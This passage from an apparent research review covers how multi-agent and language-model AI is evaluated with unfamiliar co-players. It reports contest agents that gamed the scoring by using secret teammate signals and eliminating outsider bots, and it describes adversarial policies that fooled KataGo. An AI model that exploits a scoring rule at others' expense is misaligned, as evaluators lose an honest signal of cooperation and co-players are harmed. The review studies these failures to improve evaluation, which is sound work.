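Each team submitted a group of agents for every game and could produce them by any method. In the first phase, 73 teams tested their agents in 22 public scenarios, whose bots they could study and practise with. For the next ten days, teams could see their scores in 12 hidden scenarios, but not the bots, and adjust their agents. For the final evaluation, 23 teams each picked up to three submissions. The organisers ran these in all 51 hidden scenarios, including the earlier 12, for 80 episodes per scenario (20 for eight weaker submissions).

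According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, scores in each scenario were scaled so that the worst agents in the 2022 benchmark got 0 and the best got 1, though entries could fall outside this range. The final score was the average over the scenarios in each game and then over the four games. Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1, so by the contest's standard they dealt with strangers better than any earlier agents had.

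### How the winning agents recognised their own side

The winning team wrote a separate program by hand for each game instead of training its agents. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how these programs worked.

In Territory, each of the team's agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing paint, and treated any neighbour that did not perform the same routine as an outsider. An agent can usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so the team added a second signal, which required two players to fire paint when they first saw each other. The agents also treated a player that did this more than eight times as an outsider, since a member had only eight others to signal to. The agents then claimed walls that were free or belonged to outsiders, and tried to get any outsider they could reach within range of their beams.

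The same team's agents in Clean Up lined up along a wall. After 35 steps, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others in the line only ate apples. The cleaners stopped cleaning when they saw enough other players in the water. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents preferred to collect the tokens for defecting.

Several other leading teams tried to distinguish their own agents from outsiders. One had its Clean Up agents line up beside the river, count their teammates and divide up the jobs accordingly. Another planned to identify its players in the berry game by turning them blue, an unpopular colour, but mixed up the codes for red and blue and did badly. A third team believed that the ideal policy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. It could not find a way to tell the two groups apart using the images the agents received,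 so it trained its agents to cooperate with everybody. An observer who saw these agents cooperate with strangers could not tell that their designers would have preferred them to defect.

Trivedi and colleagues compared focal returns with background returns (what the bots earned) and found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots badly off. The problem was worst among the hand-written programs. In a recording from Territory, two focal agents remove the only background player and then share the land.

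If that background player was one of the suite's aggressive bots, removing it might have been self-defence. But the winning program's rule was to attack any outsider within reach, whether or not that outsider had been aggressive.

*Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* notes that coordination between agents that recognise their teammates does not necessarily lead to an antisocial outcome. In a Clean Up scenario with bots that clean when others do, focal agents lined up to identify one another, cleaned briefly to get the bots to start cleaning, and then went to eat apples. The bots did most of the work, but everyone had a cleaner river.

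### Why hidden scenarios did not prevent this

The scoring rule made it worthwhile to tell focal players from bots. Suppose eight focal players share a map with one bot, and a focal player takes over a wall worth 10 points. If the wall belonged to another focal player, one gains 10 and the other loses 10, so the group's average stays the same. If it belonged to the bot, the average rises by 1.25 points. To get the highest score, a team should therefore protect its own players' walls and take the bot's.

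Agents that learn only by playing with one another have no outsiders to practise this on. Trivedi and colleagues say they had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between the two groups, and had not accounted for hand-written programs. A person who has read the scoring rule can design a signal without training an agent.

The hidden scenarios also resembled the 12 public ones, and AIcrowd told entrants that both sets came from the same distribution. The hidden scenarios varied in such things as the number of focal players and the mix of reciprocating and convention-following bots. A team that corrected its agents' mistakes in the public scenarios could therefore expect most of the corrections to work in the hidden ones. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that this similarity helped some teams win by specialising in a few games, and they recommend more varied scenarios.

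However, more unusual bots would not have solved the problem of group recognition. Held-out co-players expose agents that depend on the habits of particular partners, but the winning agents only needed to detect that a co-player was not a teammate. A bot from any source would almost certainly fail to perform the secret routine, and a very strange bot would be especially easy to spot.

A tester could get around this with a bot that copies the signal. If the agents spare this bot but attack another that behaves the same in every other way, their restraint depends on group membership rather than on how the stranger treats them. The tester would first have to find the signal by watching recordings or reading the program.

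### Was the fault in the agents or in the score?

The agents did what the contest rewarded. Helping the bots was not part of their task, and a team that sacrificed focal return to do so would have moved down the ranking. In Shah and colleagues' terms, this is a faulty specification rather than goal misgeneralization, because the revealed objective matched the written one, but the written one differed from the organisers' ideal.

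The suite's documentation supports this defence. Agapiou and colleagues describe a Territory scenario with a bot that does nothing, and note that any player can easily remove it, which gives the remaining players an opportunity to capture more land. For a more open version of the game, they call it rational to claim a very large share of the map when all the other players are passive. An agent that removed a harmless stranger in these scenarios would show that it understood the rules.

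The Cooperative AI Foundation's publicity for the contest, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, states that agents must cooperate to get a high per-capita return in its scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues describe a weaker condition, in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. A scenario can meet this condition and still reward exploitation. In one public scenario, for example, a focal player visits bots that always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The player can do reasonably well by cooperating, but it earns more in each encounter by defecting.

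The designers had a good reason for using focal return across the whole suite. Agapiou and colleagues explain that in games where one player's gain is another's loss, the total return of all players is always zero, so it can't be used to rank agents. None of the contest's four games is of that kind, so the organisers could have reported the total for all of them. The danger was already known in 2021, when Leibo and colleagues suggested that testers measure the bots' returns as a secondary score, because harm to bots might indicate how agents would affect people.

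So the defence means that the agents did not fail at their task, but also that their rank is poor evidence of cooperation. The rank shows that the winners earned a lot among strangers, but we need other evidence to find out how they earned it.

### Inferring abilities from a pattern of scores

The pattern of an entry's scores across different scenarios is one source of evidence. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced measurement layouts, a method for interpreting such patterns. In one example, an agent fails to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. It may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may have forgotten which wall it was, or may be unable to get there. If the agent does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, the first explanation becomes the most likely.

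A measurement layout turns this reasoning into a statistical model. People first label each task with the abilities it demands. The model then estimates which abilities best explain one agent's scores, and uses them to predict that agent's scores on other tasks.

Tešić and colleagues applied the method to the contest entries. They rescaled all scores to lie between 0 and 1 and used seven demands, including reciprocity, following conventions and being a visitor. For each entry, the expected score Λ in a scenario is a product with one factor per demand:

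$$\Lambda = \prod_{j} \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario has demand } j\\ \rho & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here *θ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the entry's ability to meet demand *j*, and *ρ*, the base chance, is a single number that stands in for every demand the scenario lacks. Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

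A simplified version with two demands, visiting and reciprocity, shows how the inference works. Suppose two entries have these average scores:

| Demands in the scenario | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Visiting only | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.47 |

With no demands, the expected score is *ρ* × *ρ*, so *ρ* is 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. With reciprocity only, it is *ρ* times the ability to reciprocate, so that ability is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.56/0.7 = 0.8 for B. Similarly, the ability to visit is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. Entry A has the higher average score, although B is twice as good at reciprocity. Unlike the averages, the model also predicts that in a scenario with both demands, A will score 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and B will score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

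The real model starts by treating every level of each ability as equally likely, allows for random variation in the scores, and produces a range of plausible values rather than exact ones.

Two of the real entries look much like the example. The winning team's best entry has an estimated ability of 0.97 for visiting and 0.42 for reciprocity, with a base chance of 0.84. An entry from a lower-ranked team has 0.52 for visiting and 0.83 for reciprocity, with a base chance of 0.81. The uncertainty is too small to explain the gap in reciprocity, since the 94% ranges are 0.38 to 0.45 and 0.76 to 0.91. With these numbers, the formula gives the winner an expected score of 0.29 in scenarios with none of the seven demands, and the other entry 0.22. In scenarios that demand only reciprocity, the winner's expected score is 0.14 and the other entry's is 0.23.

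Tešić and colleagues found that some lower-scoring entries were better than higher-scoring ones at reciprocating, following conventions and behaving well towards newcomers. The entries did not differ significantly in teaching, forgiveness or acting under time pressure. High-scoring entries also had higher base chances. The researchers think leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

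The last finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula partly produces it. Most scenarios have only a few of the seven demands, so *ρ* usually appears several times in the product. An entry that scores well everywhere will tend to get a high *ρ* for that reason alone. The contrast in reciprocity is better evidence, because it depends on how an entry's own scores differ between scenarios.

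### How far the predictions support the profiles

If the profiles describe something real, they should help predict scores that were not used to fit them. In an early version, Trivedi and colleagues fitted layouts to eight submissions using the identity of the game and four labels, and held back a tenth of the results for testing. The average squared error was 0.042 from predicting each submission's mean score every time, and 0.025 with the layouts. An assessor, a machine-learning model that predicts scores without estimating abilities, reduced it to 0.012. The profiles evidently capture some of the pattern in the scores but miss much of it.

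The 2025 study compared layouts with three assessors. All of them predicted better than the mean score for most entries, though not for some of the weakest. Two of the assessors were slightly more accurate than the layouts. For several entries, no method predicted well, so the researchers interpreted only the profiles of entries where the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

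This was an easier test than predicting results with a new kind of stranger. The researchers averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 16 results per scenario for most entries, and used 80% of the results to fit the model. They appear to have split the data by individual result rather than by scenario, so the data used to fit the model would usually have included other scores from the scenario being predicted.

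### What the labels can support

The names of the abilities come from the people who labelled the scenarios. If they had written "patience" wherever they wrote "reciprocity", the model would have produced the same numbers and predictions, and the winner's score of 0.42 for reciprocity would have been reported as 0.42 for patience. Good predictions show that the scenarios labelled "reciprocity" have something in common that affects scores, but only examining the scenarios can show whether it is reciprocity.

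Some of the labels cannot be separated. The organisers originally used 16, each marked as present or absent in a scenario. Teaching and sanctioning were present in exactly the same scenarios as each other, as were partner choice, time pressure and ostracism. Tešić and colleagues kept one label from each group. An estimate of an entry's "teaching" ability is therefore equally an estimate of its ability to sanction others, and readers would judge the entry differently if the same evidence were given the other name.

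The researchers also dropped six labels because scores were not lower where the demand was present, reasoning that a demand should make a task harder. But a label can fail this test because it is wrong, or because the entries had found a way to profit in those scenarios, which is the kind of exploitation the study was looking for. The dropped labels included defence and flexibility, so a scenario with none of the seven remaining labels counts as having no demands even though it may have required one of these.

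Even "visitor", which passed the test, does not work as a demand for every entry. The winner's estimate for visiting, 0.97, is higher than its base chance of 0.84, so the model predicts that the winner will score higher when strangers are in the majority. The winner may be good at adapting to strangers, or the visitor scenarios may offer it more strangers to exploit.

The 2025 model also does not account for which game a score came from. In the earlier analysis, which did, the winner was among the weakest entries in the prisoner's dilemma, where its program favoured defection. If many of the scenarios labelled "reciprocity" came from that game, the winner's low reciprocity might reflect one badly chosen rule rather than a general lack of the ability. Tešić and colleagues suggest that future models include the game as a factor that can bias the estimates of ability. They also recommend removing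 duplicate labels and making sure that each demand occurs in enough scenarios. It would also help to have several people label the scenarios independently and to check whether the profiles stay similar whichever person's labels are used.

### Measures that count the strangers

Background return needs no labels, because the simulation already records it. Suppose two focal players and one stranger share land worth 30 points, either equally or after the focal players have removed the stranger:

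| Measure | Equal shares | Stranger removed |
|---|---|---|
| Focal average | 10 | 15 |
| Stranger's return | 10 | 0 |
| Total return | 30 | 30 |
| Lowest return | 10 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 10 | 5.3 |

The focal average makes the removal look like an improvement. The total does not change, so the definition of social welfare that the organisers adopted would have missed the harm too. Nash welfare, a kind of average that falls when returns become more unequal, does register it. The table uses the version in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), where *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is player *i*'s return and *N* is the number of players:

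$$\text{NW} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1+R_i)\right) - 1$$

That paper averages each agent's return in Clean Up over many episodes, then reports the total, the lowest return and Nash welfare side by side. If two agents take turns at cleaning from one episode to the next, each episode looks unfair, but their average returns are equal. If the same agent always cleans, the averages remain unequal.

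Leibo and colleagues also suggested measuring inequality among the background players, which would show whether agents favour some strangers over others. But inequality would be zero in the example above, where there is only one stranger, and also if the agents ruined all the strangers equally.

Testers have to interpret background return in light of how the bots behave. Bots that always defect earn less when the focal players refuse to cooperate with them, which may be sensible. In Clean Up, an agent that spent the whole episode cleaning would give the bots a high return and earn nothing itself. A tester can account for these cases by comparing the bots' return with what they earn beside a reference agent, and by also requiring a good focal return.

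The top two teams were specialised, doing extremely well in a few games and badly in others. They still came top because scores were averaged across games and had no upper limit. For example, a team with scores of 3.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 averages 1.15 and beats a team that scores 1.1 in every game. Ranking the teams within each game would put the second team ahead in three games out of four. Trivedi and colleagues recommend this method, along with using several measures of welfare.

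The organisers changed the measure more radically for the contest's successor in 2024. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, the new contest's protocol scores an agent by the proportion of all players that follow jointly cooperative strategies, so the result depends on which strategies the designers class as cooperative.

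## Is a failure with a new partner one of goal, skill or belief?

Counting what the strangers earn helps to show how an agent treated them, but it does not explain why the agent did badly beside them. Suppose a cook in Overcooked serves ten soups with its training partner and four with a new one. The new partner may be so slow that no cook could serve more. If a better result was possible, the agent may have lacked a skill, kept to a convention, misjudged its partner or pursued something other than soup. These explanations predict different results in further tests:

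| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The partner allows no better | Train a new agent with this partner alone | The new agent scores no higher |
| Missing skill | Retrain the agent briefly with this partner, and train a fresh network for comparison | The agent learns about as slowly as the fresh network |
| Convention | Find an equally able stranger that shares the agent's convention | The score recovers |
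| Wrong belief about the partner | Let the agent see what the partner is like, for example through repeated penalties | The agent changes its behaviour |
| Different goal | Create a situation where the intended and suspected goals call for different actions, and the agent can carry out both | The agent reliably achieves the suspected goal |

The order of the tests matters, because retraining cannot raise a score that the partner limits, and an agent's choice between two goals means little if it can reach only one of them. Several explanations can also be true at once. Concluding that the agent has a different goal requires separate evidence, even when the other tests find nothing.

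### What the partner allowed

To know what the partner allowed, a tester needs a best response to it. If *J*(*π*, *π*<sub>*p*</sub>) is the average return when the agent follows policy *π* and its partner follows *π*<sub>*p*</sub>, then

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_p) = \arg\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \pi_p)$$

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, compare the agent's return with that of a best response. They call the ratio best-response proximity:

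$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi, \pi_p) = \frac{J(\pi, \pi_p)}{J(\widehat{\mathrm{BR}}(\pi_p), \pi_p)}$$

The hat marks a best response that a learning algorithm has only approximated.

Suppose an agent scores 4 with one partner and 12 with another, and the best responses to them earn 5 and 20. Its proximity is 4/5 = 0.8 with the first partner and 12/20 = 0.6 with the second. The agent therefore did better with the first partner, relative to what was possible, despite scoring lower.

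The ratio can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a rival agent scores 1 and 16 with the same partners. Its mean return is 8.5, higher than the original agent's 8, but its proximities of 0.2 and 0.8 average only 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the original agent. The rankings differ because the mean return gives more weight to how well an agent does with the most productive partners.

The toolkit combines the ratios from different partners using the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters. This makes the result less sensitive to flukes but can hide the failure a tester is looking for. If an agent's proximity is 0 with two partners and 0.9 with six others, its interquartile mean is 0.9. A tester who suspects a partner-specific proxy should therefore look at each partner's result separately.

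The ratio also breaks down when returns can be negative, as they were with the anti-expert. Regret still makes sense there.

Finding best responses takes a lot of compute because each partner needs its own training run. *ZSC-Eval* trains each test partner alongside its best response. The partner receives the game's reward plus a bonus or penalty for certain events, which gives it a distinctive style. The other player receives only the game's reward. Keeping the game's reward for both discourages sabotage. In games with more than two players, the toolkit needs a best response to every combination of partners it uses, and ten partners make 45 different pairs.

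If training doesn't find the true best response, the tested agent looks better than it is. In the Clean Up scenario where agents trained on shared reward outscored the exploiter, their proximity would have been 1.56, which is impossible with a true best response. A tester can reduce the error by using the highest return that any agent has achieved with that partner, though a better response may exist.

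In a football game, agents trained by self-play had a proximity to the best response of 0.20 with unfamiliar teammates, while agents trained with varied populations reached between 0.75 and 0.81. The self-play agents' scores were therefore not limited mainly by their teammates. In Overcooked, agents came closer to the best response with moderately skilled partners than with experts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the training populations contained too few different kinds of expert. Raw scores could easily have hidden this weakness, because a skilled partner earns more of the score.

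### Missing skill and brief retraining

Shah and colleagues define capability in terms of brief tuning, and a tester can use their definition to check whether the agent lacks a skill. The tester trains a copy of the agent with the new partner and counts how many episodes it needs to come close to the best response, then does the same with a fresh network. Suppose the fresh network needs 100,000 episodes. The agent already had most of the necessary skills if its copy needs only 500, but few of them if the copy needs 80,000. The definition sets no threshold, so the tester has to judge the cases in between.

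An agent that improves quickly when retrained probably did not lack the skill, but the improvement does not show which of the other explanations is right, because retraining can change an agent's convention, its expectations of its partner or its goal. For example, the pricing algorithms that quickly learned to collude with new rivals had mostly needed to learn new conventions.

Slow improvement is also ambiguous, because it could come from poor skill or poor exploration. An agent that always follows its partner may rarely try anything else, and so take a long time to discover a reward it could easily collect. Making the copy act at random some of the time would help to tell the two apart.

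Sometimes an agent shows that it has the skill without retraining. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which the model asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked the user what 6 was. After the user replied "6", it gave the correct answer. The reply told it nothing new, so it could already do the sum. The researchers describe its unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering.

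Another approach is to measure an agent's skills separately and predict what it could achieve by using all of them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of this potential that the agent uses:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb E[R_{\text{agent}}] - \mathbb E[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb E[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

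*R* is the return, and "full use" means the best policy available to an agent with these skills. In one task, each language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the main task.

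Most of the models the researchers tested in March and April 2025 fell short of their potential, often because they took too few measurements. Urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. The models may have failed to apply a skill in a longer task, so their shortfall need not mean that they had another goal.

The same calculation could help explain a failure with a stranger. Suppose random actions earn 0 with a new partner, the agent earns 6 and a best response earns 20. The agent's proximity is 0.3. If its separately measured skills would allow it to earn 7, it is using 6/7, or 86%, of its potential, and missing skill explains most of the shortfall. If they would allow it to earn 18, it is using only a third of its potential, and the tester has to look for another cause. The calculation depends on finding all the relevant skills, and judging a partner's reliability may be one of them.

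### An agent that trusts the wrong partner

In the treasure room with glass doors, we compared an agent that seeks the treasure with one that follows its partner. A third possibility is an agent that wants the treasure but trusts its partner to know where it is. To see how this agent differs from a follower, suppose the doors are wooden, so the agent cannot see the treasure. Each episode has several tries, and the treasure moves at random between tries. The partner always picks the wrong door.

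On the first try, the trusting agent and the follower both take the partner's door. Only their behaviour after missing the treasure can tell them apart. Suppose the trusting agent assumes that 99 partners in 100 are experts that are right 95% of the time, and that the rest are anti-experts that are wrong 95% of the time. After it has followed its partner and missed the treasure *n* times, its odds that the partner is an expert are

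$$\frac{\Pr(\text{expert})}{\Pr(\text{anti-expert})} = \frac{99}{1} \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^n$$

After one miss the odds are still 5.2 to 1, so the agent follows its partner again. After two misses the odds fall to 0.27 to 1, so the agent takes the other door from the third try on. The follower keeps taking the partner's door. A researcher who stopped after two tries would see no difference between the two.

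The more strongly the agent trusts its partner, the longer the test has to last. If the agent assumes that only one partner in 10,000 is an anti-expert, it needs four misses before it switches. If it rules out anti-experts altogether, it never switches, and penalties cannot distinguish it from a follower. The agent that followed the anti-expert through the spheres could plausibly be like this. The test also requires that an agent can notice and remember its penalties.

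A researcher can then bring back the glass doors, which make trust a much less plausible reason for following. An equivalent in the spheres experiment would have had to reveal the correct order in a way the agent already understood, but the agent had learned to get the order from the bot.

An agent's final action can also be evidence of what it believes. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) classifies the failures of agents that operate web browsers. It counts a failure as a belief failure if the agent declares the run finished when a required change is missing, and as an action failure if the run ends without such a declaration, for example after the agent repeats the same step many times. Belief failures made up 62% to 83% of text-based agents' failures. However, these labels are partly an interpretation, because an agent might declare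 a run finished out of habit.

### KataGo's mistaken confidence

The Go program KataGo allows a more direct check, because its network estimates its chance of winning at every move. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the game ends when both pass. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to beat KataGo.

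One of these adversaries got KataGo to pass too early. Under the rules KataGo had trained with, an area did not count as its territory if the adversary still had stones there. Playing without its usual look-ahead search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. After its final move, it always rated its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

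Passing would have been reasonable if KataGo had been that far ahead. The losses therefore fit a program that was trying to win but had badly misjudged the position. KataGo also had the skill to beat this opponent, since it won all 1,600 test games when the researchers barred it from passing until passing could no longer affect the result.

The researchers conjecture that KataGo misjudged these positions because they were very different from those in its self-play games. Neural networks can learn to judge them, since the adversary's own network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the games and it won 98.8%.

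With this weakness blocked, the researchers trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 possible continuations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million continuations per move, even though human amateurs could beat the adversary.

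In this case it is hard to separate belief from skill, because judging whether a ring of stones is safe is part of playing Go well. Retraining does not settle the question either. After KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings, the original adversary soon stopped winning, but with further training it learned to win again using a slightly different ring.

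*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. The last column gives results against programs that examined 65,536 continuations per move.

| Defence | Result against the known attack | Games won by an adversary trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings | No losses to the original adversary | 56% |
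| Nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and a defender | Losses in a few per cent of games | 42% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | Losses in 2.5% of games, with less search | 78% |

Defending against a fixed attack was easy, but none of the defences withstood a freshly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring. Human players can handle all the variations in much the same way, so the defended programs had probably learned to judge particular rings rather than rings in general. The retraining test has a similar limit, because an agent that quickly learns to do well with one new partner may still fail with another that differs only slightly. The tester should therefore keep some similar partners in reserve.

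The vision transformer's losses also show that the weakness does not come only from the type of network KataGo uses. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that always faces an equally strong copy of itself may have little reason to explore such positions. Nothing in these results suggests that KataGo has a goal other than winning.

### Scoring a candidate goal

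If the other explanations fail, a researcher can ask how well a suspected goal predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, introduced a measure for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The researcher writes the suspected goal as a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each outcome. The method then works out how softly optimal agents with this goal would act at every level of competence, from random to perfect. It picks the level *β* that best predicts the real agent's actions and compares those predictions with random guessing:

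$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{k}\right)\right]$$

Here *π*<sub>*β*</sub> is the softly optimal policy, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the agent's action in state *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, and *k* is the number of actions available.

For example, a mouse that can go left or right might go towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model assigns that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score for wanting cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

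In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the score for optimal policies. It was 37.8 when the gowas a single square and 18.9 when the goal was easier and any of four squares would do. Many policies do well on an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it.

When the researchers used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the same policies, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy for the four-square goal headed for the nearest squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better than the reward it was optimal for. The goal with the highest score is therefore not always the one that produced the behaviour.

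The treasure room shows how the measure could work with co-players. Suppose an agent follows its partner in 95% of episodes. The table gives the agent's scores for two candidate goals with three partners.

| Partner | Follow the partner | Get the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Anti-expert | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Picks a door at random | 0.49 | 0 |

The scores with the expert are equal because both goals predict the same moves. Surprisingly, the scores with the anti-expert are also equal, because the measure counts reliably avoiding an outcome as evidence of pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives a negative score to agents that do worse than random, which would change the middle score for the treasure to −0.49. With a partner that picks doors at random, the two goals get different scores even without this correction.

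In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask more broadly whether an agent seems to have any goal. They compare two ways of producing its policy. One is to draw a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it, and the other is to draw a policy at random. The more likely the agent's policy is under the first method than under the second, the more goal-directed the agent is. A treasure seeker and a follower could both score highly, because each is nearly optimal for some reward, so this measure would not help to tell them apart.

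### Goals or habits?

MacDermott and colleagues build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Suppose an agent enters ten four-door rooms, each with a different partner it has never met, and takes the treasure door every time. The hypothesis that it seeks the treasure predicts all ten choices. A habit unrelated to the treasure would produce the same choices by chance about once in a million times.

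The opposing argument is that a list of habits can fit any behaviour at least as well as a goal can. A list of what the agent does in every situation would describe it perfectly without mentioning the treasure. The goal-directedness measure has the same problem as inferred rewards, since any consistent habit fits a goal of acting that way. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the agent's actions out of the utility function, but the result then depends on which outcomes the researcher thought to include.

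The pricing algorithms show that the habit description is sometimes better. A trained Q-learner is a list of responses to past prices, and that list predicted its prices with every rival, while "It keeps joint profit high" described it well only with its training rival. By contrast, the prisoner's dilemma agents trained by Weis and colleagues moved towards the best response to each fixed opponent they met. The idea that they seek their own reward predicted the direction of this change. A list of responses to every possible history of moves would also describe these agents, but a researcher could hardly have written it before watching them play.

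Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour by changing the value of the outcome. Everitt and colleagues explain that such changes affect goal-directed behaviour but have relatively little effect on habits. By this standard, the agent that kept collecting shields after all the monsters had gone behaved much more like it had a habit. The test is fair only if the agent can tell that the outcome has lost its value. If a programmer secretly changes the reward for treasure to zero, a frozen agent that receives no reward signal will keep going to the treasure whether it has a goal or a habit.

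Rajcic and Søgaard object that some situations cannot support any conclusion about an agent's goals. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese has no reason to prefer one route to another, so its behaviour may look the same as aimless wandering. They accept that measuring an agent's capabilities first, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory deal with some of these problems. They also see a practical difficulty when agents interact, because a model of one mouse has to include that mouse's model of the other, and so on, until the calculation becomes unmanageable.

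Tests with frozen co-players avoid much of this difficulty. A scripted anti-expert does not reason about the agent, so the researcher has to model only one learner. The agent may still act as if its partner were reasoning about it, but the researcher can compare its actions with a best response that does not depend on that assumption. However, the results may not carry over to partners that adapt.

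Researchers often lack even a plausible list of goals to compare for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts these models with animals, whose basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, are usually reasonable guesses. If we know that a mouse wants cheese, we can infer from its route where it believes the cheese is. Without knowing the goal, we could explain the same route by a different goal or belief. If a model only produces text, it is also hard to tell which of its contradictory statements reflects what it believes. A model that works as an agent provides more evidence, because its actions may contradict its statements.

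## Do language-model agents respond to their co-players or follow fixed habits?

Researchers know which co-players a game-playing reinforcement-learning agent trained with. A language model has usually had no training in the game a researcher gives it. It gets the rules from a prompt, and all its co-players are new to it, although its training text probably included a good deal about famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Any habit it shows must come from its general training or from the wording of the prompt.

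The prompt also sets part of the model's objective. It may instruct the model to earn as much as possible or to look after the group, or it may give only the rules. If it gives only the rules, a low payoff is weak evidence of a wrong goal, because nobody asked the model to maximise its payoff. The prompt can also identify the co-player, truthfully or not, so a researcher can change the co-player's name without changing its behaviour.

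### Paying to prevent a disaster

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested five models in a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, then sees what the others contributed. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. Player *i*'s expected payoff is therefore

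$$u_i = \begin{cases} 40 - x_i & \text{if } X \ge 120\\ (1-p)(40 - x_i) & \text{if } X < 120 \end{cases}$$

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the player's total contribution and *X* is the final pool.

If everyone contributes a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 36 on average when the risk is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. The group does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly 120 when it is above. Even at high risk, a player who expects the others to give nothing does best to give nothing too, because one player's 40 units cannot reach 120 alone.

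The five models, each from a different company, were Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They played 3,950 games in all. The standard prompt calls the pool a "climate account", states that the group must reach the target, and includes two hints at an equal split. It does not specify what the player should try to achieve.

In 550 of the games, six copies of one model played together at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 100%.

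| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average payoff was 25.5. Every model except Grok contributed roughly the fair share at every risk above zero, whether the risk was 10% or 90%. In the original experiment with these rules, human groups reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

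Models with the same success rate can play very differently. Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Gemini's players nearly always gave 2 units per round, while Grok's kept contributing after the pool was full. Qwen's players gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, and then almost all gave nothing in the tenth. Nine rounds bring in 108 units, so the groups missed the target by one round of contributions. Qwen's players skipped the last contribution as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so the habit seems to depend on the round number rather than on the amount in the pool.

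### Why wasted contributions are good evidence

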